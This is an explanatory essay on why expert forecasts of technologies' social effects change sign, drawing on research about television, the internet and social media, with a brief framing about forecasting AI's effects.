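# Why early expert forecasts of a technology's social effects change sign, and what that implies for AI

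## What does it mean for a forecast of social effects to change sign?

As a new technology spreads, economists, psychologists, political scientists and other specialists try to predict whether it will do people good or harm. The sign of their forecast is positive if they expect a benefit and negative if they expect a harm. Sometimes the sign reverses, which means that specialists who had largely expected good come to see harm within about a decade, or the other way round. Social media is a recent example. Schiffrin (2017) recalls in *Disinformation and Democracy* that people in 2011 hailed Facebook as a platform that would bring democracy to the world. Six years later, Schiffrin wrote that disinformation on social media had undermined democracy globally.

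This change of mind about social media has at least three possible explanations. Social media's effects on politics may have changed, researchers may have learned more about effects it already had, or people may have begun to care more about elections in rich democracies than about protests under dictators. The same question arises for television and the early internet. It matters for AI because specialists are again forecasting effects on work, learning and politics, and other people have to decide how far to trust the sign of their forecasts.

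### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of effect

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, or when, while an effect forecast predicts what the technology will do to people or institutions. For example, "a phone will translate speech in real time within five years" is a capability forecast, and "fewer people will then learn foreign languages" is an effect forecast. The effect forecast can be wrong even if the phone works perfectly.

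The telegraph shows that a forecast can be right about a technology's capability but wrong about its social effects. In *Liberation Technology*, the political scientist Diamond (2010) recalls that people once hailed the telegraph as a tool for peace and understanding. News that had taken weeks to cross the world now arrived at once, but what followed, Diamond notes, was the bloodiest century in human history. Diamond defines a "liberation technology" as any information and communication technology that *can* expand political, social and economic freedom. This definition describes a capability and doesn't predict that freedom will expand. Diamond thought that political organisation and strategy, together with deeper social and economic forces, would determine whether democrats or autocrats won.

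Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar distinction for AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A forecaster could therefore be right about drug discovery and badly wrong about when patients will benefit. Their argument is mostly about pace. The direction of social effects is also hard to forecast, because it depends on what people use a capability for.

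### What gives an effect its sign

*Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the health-evidence organisation Cochrane, defines an effect as the contrast between the outcomes of two groups that receive different treatment. A reviewer therefore has to specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome before asking whether the effect is positive or negative. The question "Is social media good for society?" specifies only the intervention. A question about a technology that spreads over decades also needs to specify a time period.

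In *Technology and History*, the historian Kranzberg (1986) stated as a law that "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral," meaning that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances. A leading example was the insecticide DDT, which raised farm yields and killed disease-carrying pests but also threatened the food chain of birds and fishes. Western countries banned it, since they could afford substitutes, but India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, DDT cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. The sign of DDT's effect is therefore negative when judged by harm to birds in a country with substitutes, but positive when judged by malaria deaths in India.

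Whether the factory system looks harmful or beneficial depends on the period and the comparison. Early mill workers and miners laboured under harsh conditions, yet some economic historians argue that industrialisation raised workers' living standards in the long run. Kranzberg also cites the historian Fernand Braudel's view that conditions on the medieval manor were even worse.

The comparison is probably the easiest of these to get wrong, because nobody can observe the world without the technology. In March 2008 Malaysia's ruling coalition had its worst election result in half a century, more than eight years after the independent news site Malaysiakini opened. Diamond thinks online journalism helped, but concedes that its influence is hard to disentangle from that of a better-educated population and a changing political opposition. (The telegraph story has the same hole in it. For all anyone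 knows, the century would have been bloodier without the telegraph.)

Even a well-measured effect can lack an agreed sign. In *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) examined 496 articles on digital media and politics and, where possible, coded the findings as beneficial or detrimental to democracy. They counted falling trust in government as detrimental in an established democracy. In their summary of causal studies from authoritarian states, they left open whether it was beneficial or detrimental, because a loss of trust there may be a step towards removing an oppressive regime.

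"Good for society" bundles many such effects together. The net effect is benefits minus harms, after a decision on which outcomes count and how much:

net effect = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Each *e* is the effect on one outcome, positive if the technology helps, and each *w* is the weight the person judging gives that outcome. Nobody can observe the true values of *e*, so forecasters rely on estimates. If benefits and harms nearly cancel, a small change in any term can change the sign of the total.

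### Three things that can change

An early judgement of a technology's social effects can differ from a later one because the effects changed, because the evidence about them changed, or because people weigh the effects differently. Any of these could change how people judge a navigation app that sends drivers down side streets to avoid traffic.

Suppose only a few drivers have a navigation app in its first year. They get to work four minutes sooner, and hardly anyone else notices. Eight years later most drivers have it, the side streets jam, and the average commute is three minutes longer than it would be without the app. Both measurements are correct, because the effect itself changed between them.

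Suppose instead that the app slowed its users by the same amount all along, and only the evidence changed. The first researchers compared users with non-users and found that users arrived five minutes sooner, but only because keen early users tended to live closer to work. A later team gave out the app by lottery and found that it slowed users by a minute.

A forecast can also change sign because people weigh the same effects differently. Suppose everyone agrees throughout that the app saves each driver four minutes a day and makes the side streets noisier at night. City planners at first count only the drivers' time and praise the app. Some years later, they decide that residents' sleep matters more and want to restrict it.

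In principle, researchers can use data to tell these explanations apart. If the effect changed, a sound method will give the old sign on old data and the new sign on new data. If the evidence changed, a better method will reverse the old sign even on the old data. If only the weights changed, every re-analysis will give the same estimates, and the disagreement is about how to value the estimated effects. In practice, the old data are often missing or too sparse for the better method, so some guesswork remains.

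Real cases also mix the three. Kranzberg writes that people in the nineteenth century took factory smoke as a sign of a region's prosperity and only later recognised that it was damaging the environment. Part of that shift came from new knowledge and part, presumably, from people valuing clean air more. The remedy then changed the effect itself. Taller chimneys kept soot off nearby towns but sent sulphur dioxide high into the air, and it came down as acid rain hundreds of miles away.

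### Four results of a second look

A true reversal occurs when better evidence puts an effect on the other side of zero from the early verdict, for the same outcome, the same sort of people and the same comparison. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes one such result, from a trial of wearable activity trackers among adults in a weight-loss programme. After two years, the people with trackers had lost 3.5 kg, and those who recorded their progress on a website had lost 5.9 kg. This was only one trial, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no systematic review that had checked the result for weight loss.

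In a fade to zero, unlike a sign change, the expected or early measured effect turns out to be absent or negligible. One example from the same collection is thigh-length compression stockings, which doctors used to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Clots developed in 10% of patients with the stockings and 10.5% of those without. The stockings also caused more adverse events, so the net effect of a technology can turn negative even when its effect on one outcome fades to zero.

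The medical literature groups effects that fade to zero with effects that change sign. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count as a "medical reversal" any established practice that a randomised trial finds no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They found 396, about a quarter of the roughly 1,640 trials in their sample that tested an established practice. Most of the examples they describe are closer to a fade to zero than to a change of sign, so the figure is not a rate of sign reversal. A trial can also fail to detect an effect that exists. One of the 396 is yearly mammography for women in their forties. The trial's estimate was 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the data were compatible with anything from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the practice may have a modest benefit.

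A split effect is positive for some people or countries and negative for others. It can look like an effect that has faded to zero. If an app raises half of a class's marks by five points and lowers the other half's by five, for example, its average effect is zero. A split effect can also look like a true reversal if early researchers study the people who gain and later ones study the people who lose. Something similar may have happened with social media. Tucker, Theocharis and colleagues (2017) point out in *From Liberation to Turmoil* that the hopes of liberation concerned authoritarian regimes, whereas one of the later fears concerned antisystem movements in democracies, so the hopes and that fear could both have been justified.

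The remaining possibility is that the measured effect stays the same but people judge it differently, as with the planners who came to care about residents' sleep. The early forecasters in such a case made no factual mistake, so better data would not have prevented the reversal. But the reversal would have been easier to understand if they had stated plainly what they were counting.

### A test for claimed reversals

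It is easier to claim that experts changed their minds than to check whether they did. It helps to ask whether there was a documented consensus, whether it reversed within about ten years, and whether the later view was better supported than the earlier one.

An expert consensus here means that a clear majority of the relevant specialists give the same answer. The evidence for it has to be a survey, a joint statement or a literature review, rather than enthusiastic headlines or memory, because specialists can disagree about whether they ever had a consensus. In a conversation hosted by the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, Karpf, Jackson and Miller discuss why "we" were so wrong about the liberating effects of new media. David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that "we" were wrong, but Sarah Jackson, who also studies communication, doubts that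 "we" ever agreed. Schiffrin lists several dissenters, including the writer Evgeny Morozov, who warned before the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 that governments could use the internet for surveillance. Diamond, whose essay had "liberation technology" in its title, wrote that the optimists and the pessimists both had a point.

The later consensus needs the same proof as the earlier one. *Social media and democracy* (Lever, 2017), a news-agency report on the souring mood, quotes the author Emily Parker, who cautioned against both idealising and demonising social networks, which had "always been a double-edged sword".

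The ten-year limit is approximate. It focuses the report on forecasts that experts made and then gave up within their own careers, soon enough for the mistake to have affected policy. Over much longer periods, both the technology and the people judging it are likely to change.

The latest opinion may not be the correct one, so it matters whether the later view was better supported. Karpf suspects that public discussion of technology always reflects current politics. If so, people will judge a technology more harshly in a gloomy decade, whatever its effects. Schiffrin reached a forceful verdict in 2017 but conceded in the same essay that nobody knew whether disinformation had affected the 2016 American election.

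### The kinds of study behind the verdicts

How well a study supports a verdict depends largely on which other explanations it can rule out. If a study finds only a correlation between heavy use of a platform and low trust in government, the platform may lower trust, distrustful people may seek out the platform, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. Much of the evidence on social effects is correlational. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found only 24 articles with causal evidence among their 496, not counting studies of tools that advise people how to vote.

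A longitudinal study follows the same people or places over time. It can show which change came first, and it can remove the influence of people's fixed traits by comparing each person with their earlier self. It cannot remove the influence of other things that change along with the technology, such as a recession in the same year.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the technology, so the groups differ on average in nothing else. Researchers in one American experiment set people's web browsers to open on partisan news sites. They found no substantial shift in political opinions, but a lasting loss of trust in mainstream media. Randomisation is the strongest protection against misleading comparisons, though not a complete one. Ioannidis (2005) followed up highly cited clinical studies and found that those without randomisation were contradicted most often, but warned that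 later work can refute randomised trials too, especially small ones. Randomised experiments can also miss effects that appear only when a technology is widely used, which matters particularly for social effects. For example, giving a navigation app to a few hundred randomly chosen drivers would not reveal the traffic jam that forms once everybody has it.

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control sorts people into the groups being compared, as when broadband cables reach one district years before a similar one. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' review drew partly on natural experiments for its evidence that wider access to an unrestricted internet lowered trust in the political system in Asian authoritarian states. Natural experiments can cover whole populations over long periods, but their results are convincing only to the extent that the sorting had nothing to do with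 the outcome. If the cables went to richer districts first, wealth could account for some of the difference between districts.

A systematic review collects all the studies that meet criteria fixed in advance and assesses their combined findings. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues registered their question and search strategy beforehand, which made it harder to pick studies that favored a particular conclusion. A review still has the flaws of the literature it draws on. If researchers don't publish their null results, the published effects will be too large or too consistent. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues noticed that null results were scarce for some outcomes and appealed through large mailing lists for unpublished work, but received none that met their criteria.

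## Did experts reverse their view of television?

The high hopes for television before 1950 and the harsh verdicts afterwards came mostly from different people, who were often judging different things. Even so, writers often present television as a technology that experts first welcomed and later deplored. Smithsonian Magazine's *Predictions for Educational TV in the 1930s*, for example, describes it as the best hope for enlightening Americans before it became the "idiot box".

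### Hopes before there was an audience

Dunlap (1932), in *The Outlook for Television*, asked eight prominent men what television would do over the next ten to twenty years. George Cutten, the president of Colgate University, thought a college education might reach every home and wondered whether colleges would still be necessary as formal institutions. Colonel Theodore Roosevelt, then governor general of the Philippines, expected "more intelligent, more concerted action from an electorate" that could see and hear its leaders. The advertising executive Bruce Barton thought the more television informed people, the more they would depend on newspapers. Lee de Forest, a radio inventor, hoped television would reacquaint people with home and family. He also expected viewers to pay by rental or meter, which would spare them the advertising they endured on radio.

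De Forest had only recently changed his mind about television. Elon University's timeline *1920s – 1960s: Television* quotes him in 1926 calling it a commercial and financial impossibility. By 1932 he expected it to be in most well-to-do homes in the populous parts of America within ten years. This one expert's reversal concerned television's capability and adoption rather than its social effects.

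Universities had begun to experiment by then. In 1933, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the University of Iowa became the first American university to broadcast television. It planned weekly illustrated lectures, which viewers had to hear over a radio because the television signal carried no sound. In 1935 C. C. Clark, a professor at New York University, taught a class from home over two-way shortwave radio, and the magazine *Short Wave Craft* took this as a preview of televised teaching. The experiments showed that a lecturer could reach students at a distance, but not that many people would choose to watch. Many university radio stations had started with similar hopes and then lost their audiences.

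The grandest forecast came from David Sarnoff, the president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), in a 1939 article reprinted in RCA's *Pioneering in Television* (1946). Sarnoff expected the best teachers in the country to lecture to millions of children at once, and thought Americans might reach "the highest general cultural level of any people" in history. Radio had introduced millions of people to symphonies and opera, and he reasoned that television would do the same for drama, dance and painting. He also expected less "sales talk", because a picture of a product would need few words. RCA had by then spent more than $10 million on television, so Sarnoff had a commercial interest in promoting it. But he also warned that television could make propaganda more powerful, pointing to what dictators had done with radio in Europe, and said the hope of national uplift depended on the medium's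 "proper use".

Other people had doubts from the start. *Television* (1938) was a book about the struggle to control the industry. In its introduction, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, called the "demoralization of the home" a more important question than monopoly. The American Historical Association's *What Is the Future of Television?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for American soldiers, said the hope of a "utopia by the fireside" might be "a lot of hot air". More than 70% of evening radio programmes in 1942 were not educational, and listeners preferred the comedy of Charlie McCarthy, a ventriloquist's dummy, to a round table of University of Chicago professors. Advertisers paid for radio and would probably pay for television too. The association still expected television to become a valuable tool for mass education, though education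 would not be its main use.

Sarnoff's forecast drew on the best radio programs and the pamphlet's on the most popular ones, which were the better guide to what American television would broadcast.

### What the critics were judging

According to Elon University, about 8,000 American homes had a television in 1946 and 45.7 million in 1960. Critics in the 1950s could therefore judge real programmes, most of which were not the ones Cutten and Sarnoff had imagined.

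Fortune's *TV's time of trouble* (1951) gives an economic reason. The FCC had stopped issuing licences in 1948 because neighbouring stations were interfering with one another, which left 107 stations on the air. The networks competed for time on those stations by outbidding one another for popular entertainers. A good one-hour show eventually cost an advertiser about $100,000, and advertisers wanted the programme before theirs to draw a large audience. Educational and public-service programmes could rarely do that, so the networks dropped many of them.

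The National Association of Educational Broadcasters monitored a week of television in the country's biggest market and found no serious music. News took up 5% of the time and public events 1%, even though President Truman gave the State of the Union address that week. The association counted 2,723 commercials, which averaged more than two minutes each on weekdays, contrary to Sarnoff's prediction. After the educators complained, the FCC tentatively reserved 209 stations for education. It set aside 242 channels in 1952, but within a year it was clear that there was too little money to make programmes for them.

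Meanwhile, social scientists were studying the viewers. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) describe two of the better early studies. In 1950 and 1951 Eleanor Maccoby surveyed 622 children in Boston, matching those with and without television by age, sex and social class. The children with television went to bed almost half an hour later and spent less time on reading, homework and active play. In 1959 another team compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day, and gave up 33 minutes of play and 13 minutes of sleep, among other things. These studies showed how television changed children's days but could not show whether it left them worse off.

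Some of the alarm had much weaker support. Hall, in *The dream world of television*, quotes the psychiatrist Eugene Glynn, who observed in 1956 how adults with depression and schizophrenia used television. Glynn inferred that children raised with it would develop the traits that it satisfied in these patients, including a longing to be infants "in Mother's lap". There is a large gap between what sick adults enjoy and what healthy children become, and the passage that Hall quotes offers nothing to bridge it. (New media regularly attract fears of this kind.)

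The best-known verdict came from Newton Minow, a lawyer whom President Kennedy had just appointed to chair the FCC. In *Television and the Public Interest*, Minow (1961) told broadcasters that anyone who watched their stations for a whole day would see "a vast wasteland". As evidence, he cited the networks' tentative schedule for the next season, which gave 59 of 73½ prime-time hours to action-adventure, situation comedy, variety, quizzes and films. He added that young children spent as much time watching television as in school, but cited no study of television's effects on them.

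Minow's speech harshly criticised the programmes but was hopeful about the medium. He said that nothing was better than television when it was good, expected educational television to make an "enormous contribution", and threatened to stop renewing licences automatically if broadcasters did not improve. Sarnoff had said that television would bring cultural uplift if it was used properly. Minow largely agreed about what television could do, but complained that broadcasters were not using it properly.

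### The forecast of conformity

A different group of critics feared that television would make people obedient. *Where the Media Critics Went Wrong*, an essay in American Heritage, collects their forecasts. The social theorist Theodor Adorno wrote in 1954 that the message of the mass media was always "identification with the status quo". The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld warned that the media might turn people's energies "from active participation into passive knowledge". Another sociologist, Leo Lowenthal, thought that fantasies of wealth and adventure cut short any revolutionary tendency.

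The critics' reasoning was plausible. Advertisers need large audiences, and the safest way to hold one is to offend nobody, so sponsors would favour programmes that did not challenge the existing order. People who spent their evenings watching these programmes would have less time for politics and less interest in it. The critics had also just lived through a war in which propaganda seemed to have swayed whole populations.

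The American Heritage essay treats the protests of the 1960s as a refutation of the prediction that television would make people docile. It explains that commercial entertainment, unlike wartime propaganda, did not repeat a single message on every channel. Milton Berle, the biggest television star of the early years, broke the rules of decorum, and many Westerns were about townspeople taking up arms against a local tyrant. A Senate subcommittee that began investigating television and juvenile crime in 1954 worried that television stirred young people up rather than making them docile, and complained that the judges and policemen on screen were too often dishonest or stupid.

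If the critics meant that television would leave Americans too docile to rebel, the protests of the 1960s proved them wrong, especially since so many of the protesters were young and had grown up with television. But the critics may have meant only that television makes people less politically active than they would otherwise be. The protests are little evidence against that claim, since nobody knows how much protest there would have been without television. The Vietnam War and the struggle over civil rights could have brought people into the streets even if television had a pacifying effect. Television could also have helped bring them out, and American Heritage's essay remarks that many of the critics ended up blaming it for the unrest. If so, they reversed their own forecast with no better evidence than that the unrest and the spread of television happened around the same time.

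Testing the modest claim would take a natural experiment, and decades later an economist found one for voting.

### Television and voter turnout

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the fact that television reached some American cities more than ten years before others. The delays were partly accidental, because the government banned new stations during the Second World War and the FCC froze licensing from 1948 to 1952. After stations opened, the share of households with television in many markets rose from almost zero to 70% in about five years.

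Gentzkow followed 3,081 counties with a model of this form:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δᵣₜ + γTVᵢₜ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the percentage of eligible voters in county *i* who voted for Congress in year *t*. The term α accounts for permanent differences between counties, and δ accounts for anything that affected a county's whole region in that year. X stands for other characteristics, such as income and the closeness of the race, and ε is random error. TV is the number of years since the county's first station opened, so γ is the change in turnout for each extra year of television.

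The main problem with this design is that large, rich cities got television first, and voting might have been changing there for other reasons. But broadcast signals travel about 100 miles, so Chicago's stations also reached Newton County, Indiana, which had no urban population. Gentzkow could therefore compare rural counties that happened to be near a big city with rural counties that were not. He also divided the counties into thirds by each of six characteristics, including population and income, and estimated the effect separately in each of the 18 groups. The effect was negative in all of them and statistically significant in 17.

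With the full set of controls, each year of television lowered turnout in off-year elections, when there is no presidential race, by 0.196 percentage points. The estimate for presidential years was only 0.067 points a year, and the true effect could easily be zero. Gentzkow calculated that by 1970 television had cut off-year turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, about half of the decline since the 1950s. Other versions of the model put the figure between 4.1 and 9.5 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

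The likely reason is that television replaced better sources of political news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and in the early 1950s network radio carried about seven times as much scheduled news as network television. When television arrived, people read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio. In a national survey from 1952, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, particularly those for Congress.

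This result counts against Barton's expectation that television would make people depend more on newspapers, and against Roosevelt's hope for a more intelligent electorate. It partly supports the critics of passivity. Lazarsfeld had feared that people would participate less in politics even as they learned more about it, but in off-year elections they seem to have participated less because they knew less. The result does not suggest that television made them more obedient.

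The effect also seems to depend on the kind of television. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) examined Norway, where the public broadcaster extended its signal during the 1960s and 1970s and geography largely determined which municipalities got it first. There, television could raise political participation. Norway and the United States differ in many other ways, including how people vote, so the contrast doesn't establish that public broadcasting helps democracy or that commercial broadcasting harms it. The finding that television lowers turnout describes America in the 1950s and 1960s and may not hold elsewhere.

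### Children in America and women in India

Gentzkow and Shapiro used the same uneven arrival of stations to study children, with data from a 1965 survey that tested more than 300,000 pupils in the sixth, ninth and twelfth grades. In a town that got television in 1954, the twelfth-graders had already turned six when it arrived, while the sixth-graders had it throughout their preschool years. If preschool television did lasting damage, the sixth-graders in such a town should have done worse relative to the twelfth-graders than in towns where both groups had grown up with television.

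Experts did not reverse their view of television. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each extra year of preschool television raised average test scores by 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on an IQ scale. The true effect could be zero, but they could rule out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Earlier research had found that children who watched more television did worse at school, but that correlation may have reflected the sort of families in which children watched a lot.

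The average effect was small, but it varied between groups of children. Television improved reading, vocabulary and general knowledge most among children whose families did not mainly speak English, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and children who were not white. For children of highly educated parents, the effect was smaller and may have been negative. Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute the difference to what children would otherwise have been doing. Television sets a child back if it replaces being read to, but may help if the child would otherwise have had little conversation in English.

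The study covers only the effect of preschool viewing on long-run test scores, and only for the programmes of the 1950s. It can't show whether television made children more violent, or how viewing affected the schoolchildren whose homework and sleep Maccoby had measured.

In poorer countries, television could do much more to change what people knew of the world. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed individuals in rural India for three years as cable television reached some of their villages. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. More girls enrolled in school, and women had fewer children, mostly because they waited longer between births. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

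Jensen and Oster argue that changes already under way in the villages do not explain the results. Viewers may only have learned which answers sound modern, but that would not so easily explain the changes in schooling and births. Cable also brought rural attitudes closer to urban ones. A mid-century critic might have called that conformity, though most people would consider the new view of women an improvement.

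### Was there a consensus, and did it reverse?

There is little evidence that experts agreed about television early on. Dunlap chose eight prominent men, only some of whom had any expertise in education or politics, and one of them chaired RCA's board. Nobody surveyed the relevant specialists. The doubts expressed in 1938 and 1945 show that informed people disagreed before most Americans had seen a television set.

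The public mood darkened within ten years. Sarnoff's company was still reprinting the hopeful forecasts in 1946, and critics were outspoken by the early 1950s. But the optimists did not generally recant. Gentzkow quotes the broadcasting executives Sig Mickelson and Frank Stanton, who were still promising a broader democracy and a closer link between Washington and the people in 1960 and 1962. The clearest consensus came much later, on a narrower question. In a 2004 survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, the vast majority of paediatricians believed that television harmed brain development in children under five.

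The later, darker view was better supported only for some outcomes. The pessimists were closer to the truth about American voting. For preschool children, the best evidence from the 1950s shows little or no average harm, so the feared effect seems to have faded to zero rather than reversed. Television also improved women's status in rural India, a benefit neither side had been discussing. Television is therefore a better example of rival forecasts about different outcomes, several of which were wrong, than of experts reversing a shared view.

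The hopes and the later criticism did both concern the quality of programmes. Even there, the disagreement was mainly about whether good programmes would be made, rather than what they would do for people. Sarnoff had assumed that broadcasters would supply them, and the American Historical Association had asked who would pay for them.

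## Why has the answer on the internet and well-being changed twice?

Psychologists could follow some of the internet's first home users from the day they went online, whereas the optimists of the 1930s had no television audience to study. Even so, the measurements didn't settle how the internet affects well-being. In 1998 a team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh linked internet use to loneliness and depressive symptoms. By 2009 reviewers were describing mostly good effects on teenagers. Worry about social media has since grown so much that in December 2025 Australia began requiring ten large platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts.

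### The families who went online in 1995

For the HomeNet study, the Carnegie Mellon team gave computers and internet access to 93 Pittsburgh families in 1995 and 1996. They recruited the families through high-school journalism programmes and neighbourhood development organisations. Software recorded how long each person spent online, how much email they handled and which websites they visited. The participants answered questions about their mood and social lives just before they started and again in May 1997.

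Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one or two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families and have smaller social circles. They also became lonelier and showed more depressive symptoms. The paper called this a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually improves well-being.

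The changes were small, with the average person's nearby social circle shrinking from 24 people to 23. Newspaper coverage was more dramatic, including a New York Times story headlined "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". Shaw and Gant's *In Defense of the Internet* partly blamed the study for a "decidedly negative" turn in public opinion.

HomeNet had no comparison group without the internet, so the team had to compare heavier users with lighter ones. In simplified form, their later analyses used a model like this:

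Yᵢ₂ = α + ρYᵢ₁ + βUᵢ + εᵢ

Y₁ and Y₂ are person *i*'s scores for an outcome such as loneliness in an earlier and a later survey. U is the person's internet use in between, ε is again random error, and β is the change in loneliness that goes with more use. Including the earlier score largely deals with the possibility that people who were already lonely went online more. But a teenager who fell out with her friends halfway through the study might have become lonelier and spent more time online as a result, and a researcher using this model would wrongly attribute her added loneliness to the internet.

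The sample was another reason for doubt, because these families were sociable and had strong ties, and in 1995 few of their friends and relatives had internet access. Going online therefore probably took time away from the people they knew.

### The same families two years later

The team surveyed the families again in February 1998. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001), Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues analysed data from the 208 people who had completed two of the three surveys. They allowed the effect of internet use to differ between the earlier and later periods.

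Depressive symptoms rose with internet use during the first 12 to 18 months, then fell with it. Loneliness also rose with use at first but later had no relation to it. Over the full two to three years, the team found no effect on family communication or the size of people's social circles. Only stress kept rising with use. The team reported these results in the journal article *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) and wrote that the negative effects had "dissipated".

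For most of these outcomes, the early harm faded to zero. Only depressive symptoms changed sign, and the team could not tell why. By 1998 the families had more experience with the internet, more of their friends were online, and the internet offered more. The first result may also have been partly a fluke, since 169 people in one city is a small sample for such small effects.

### A failed experiment and a second sample

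The team also tried to run a true experiment. In 1998 they recruited 406 people from Pittsburgh-area households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They offered free internet service to a randomly chosen half of the households with new computers and gave the other half $225 instead, as a comparison group.

But within six months 84% of the comparison households had bought their own internet access, only ten percentage points below the 94% with access in the group that got it free. If home internet raised people's scores on some measure of well-being by five points, the two groups' averages would differ by only half a point, which a study of this size could easily miss. The team merged the groups and went back to comparing heavier and lighter users. The television buyers, only 28% of whom had internet access after six months, at least gave the team more people who were seldom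 or never online.

This time the results were mostly positive. Over the year, people who used the internet more gained larger social circles, nearby and far away. They saw more of their family and friends in person, trusted other people more, and were more often in a good mood. But heavier users also became more stressed, knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there.

The benefits went mainly to extraverts. Those who used the internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while introverts who used it more became lonelier and lost self-esteem. Kiesler and colleagues had set out two rival predictions. Either the internet would compensate people who lacked company by giving them a new way to find it, or "the rich get richer", because sociable people would use it to see even more of their friends. The results favoured the second prediction. A sample with more introverts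 might therefore have produced another negative result overall.

The original sample had more teenagers, more minority households and more computer novices than the second, so Kiesler and colleagues didn't compare the two directly. But the original families' later results resembled those of the second sample, which suggested to the researchers that the internet had changed. Kraut told Carnegie Mellon News (2001) that it had become "a better place to be and live" than in 1995.

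### Friends came online and the tools changed

In *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (2009), Valkenburg and Peter reviewed a decade of research and gave two reasons why later studies found benefits where earlier ones had found harm.

One reason was that teenagers' friends had come online. In an early Israeli study that linked internet use to having fewer friends, only 11% of the adolescents were online, so a teenager on the internet was mostly talking to strangers. By 2009 the vast majority of adolescents in Western countries had access and could use it to keep up with people they already knew.

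The tools had also changed. The popular tools of the 1990s, such as public chat rooms and text-based games, mostly connected strangers. Instant messaging and social networking sites were better suited to talking with friends, and 84% to 88% of adolescents in European and American surveys used instant messaging for this.

Valkenburg and Peter also proposed a mechanism. People who cannot see each other worry less about how they come across, they argued, so teenagers find it easier to write about their feelings than to talk about them. Sharing feelings brings friends closer, and close friendships make teenagers happier. In a study that followed adolescents for a year, those who disclosed more about themselves online later had better friendships. Valkenburg and Peter admitted that they had only circumstantial evidence that online disclosure improves well-being through friendship.

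The benefits Valkenburg and Peter described depended on how teenagers used the internet. Teenagers gained if they mainly talked with existing friends, while chatting with strangers or browsing alone had no effect or a negative one. They were less careful about HomeNet, writing that the follow-up of the original families had found improvements in social connectedness and well-being. In those families, most of the harms had disappeared, but the improvements came mainly from the second sample.

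A later project fits their account only in part. HomeNetToo gave computers and internet access to 117 adults in a low-income community in the American Midwest and followed them for 16 months. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side* reports that participants spent about 43 minutes a day online but sent only three emails a week, probably because few of their friends and relatives had internet access. Internet use had no detectable effect on their mood or friendships, which suggests that being online before one's friends is not enough to cause the harm seen in the Pittsburgh families. However, the participants almost never used chat rooms, so the result is still compatible with the idea that harm comes from spending time with strangers.

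### New evidence of harm

Valkenburg and Peter gave Facebook as an example of a site that helped teenagers keep up with friends. Within about ten years, economists were paying people to stop using Facebook so they could measure the effect on well-being.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited American adults who used Facebook and randomly chose some of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They paid people to stay off the site and checked that they did, which avoided the problem that had ruined the HomeNet experiment. Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent some of that time watching television alone and some with family and friends. Deactivation raised their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would be a little over one point on an IQ scale, but it also left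 them knowing less about the news.

This is much stronger evidence about cause than HomeNet could provide, but it comes from adults who left individually while their friends stayed. A teenager who is the only one in her class without an account may miss out on parties and jokes. If the whole class left together, nobody would miss out in that way, and the benefit might be larger.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) came closer to measuring the effect on a whole community. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, much as television had reached American cities. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived at their college, compared with that of students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook was still a fairly simple site then, so the finding counts against the view that social media was harmless until its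 designers made it addictive. In the same years, surveys of younger teenagers were finding benefits from online contact with friends. At least for college students, then, part of the later concern seems to come from better evidence about an effect that already existed.

### What 120 researchers accepted

By the early 2020s, the main worry was about adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were damaging young people's mental health. For *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (2025), Capraro, Globig and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers about 26 claims from Haidt's book. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer in rounds and respond to a summary of the others' answers. Haidt helped draft the claims but did not analyse the answers.

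At the start, the organisers asked 150 experts for their overall opinion. About 26% thought smartphones and social media had a negative effect on adolescents' mental health, and 4% thought the effect was positive. Two-thirds said it depended on the context. Capraro and colleagues concede that this option may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen a side, since nearly everything depends on context to some extent.

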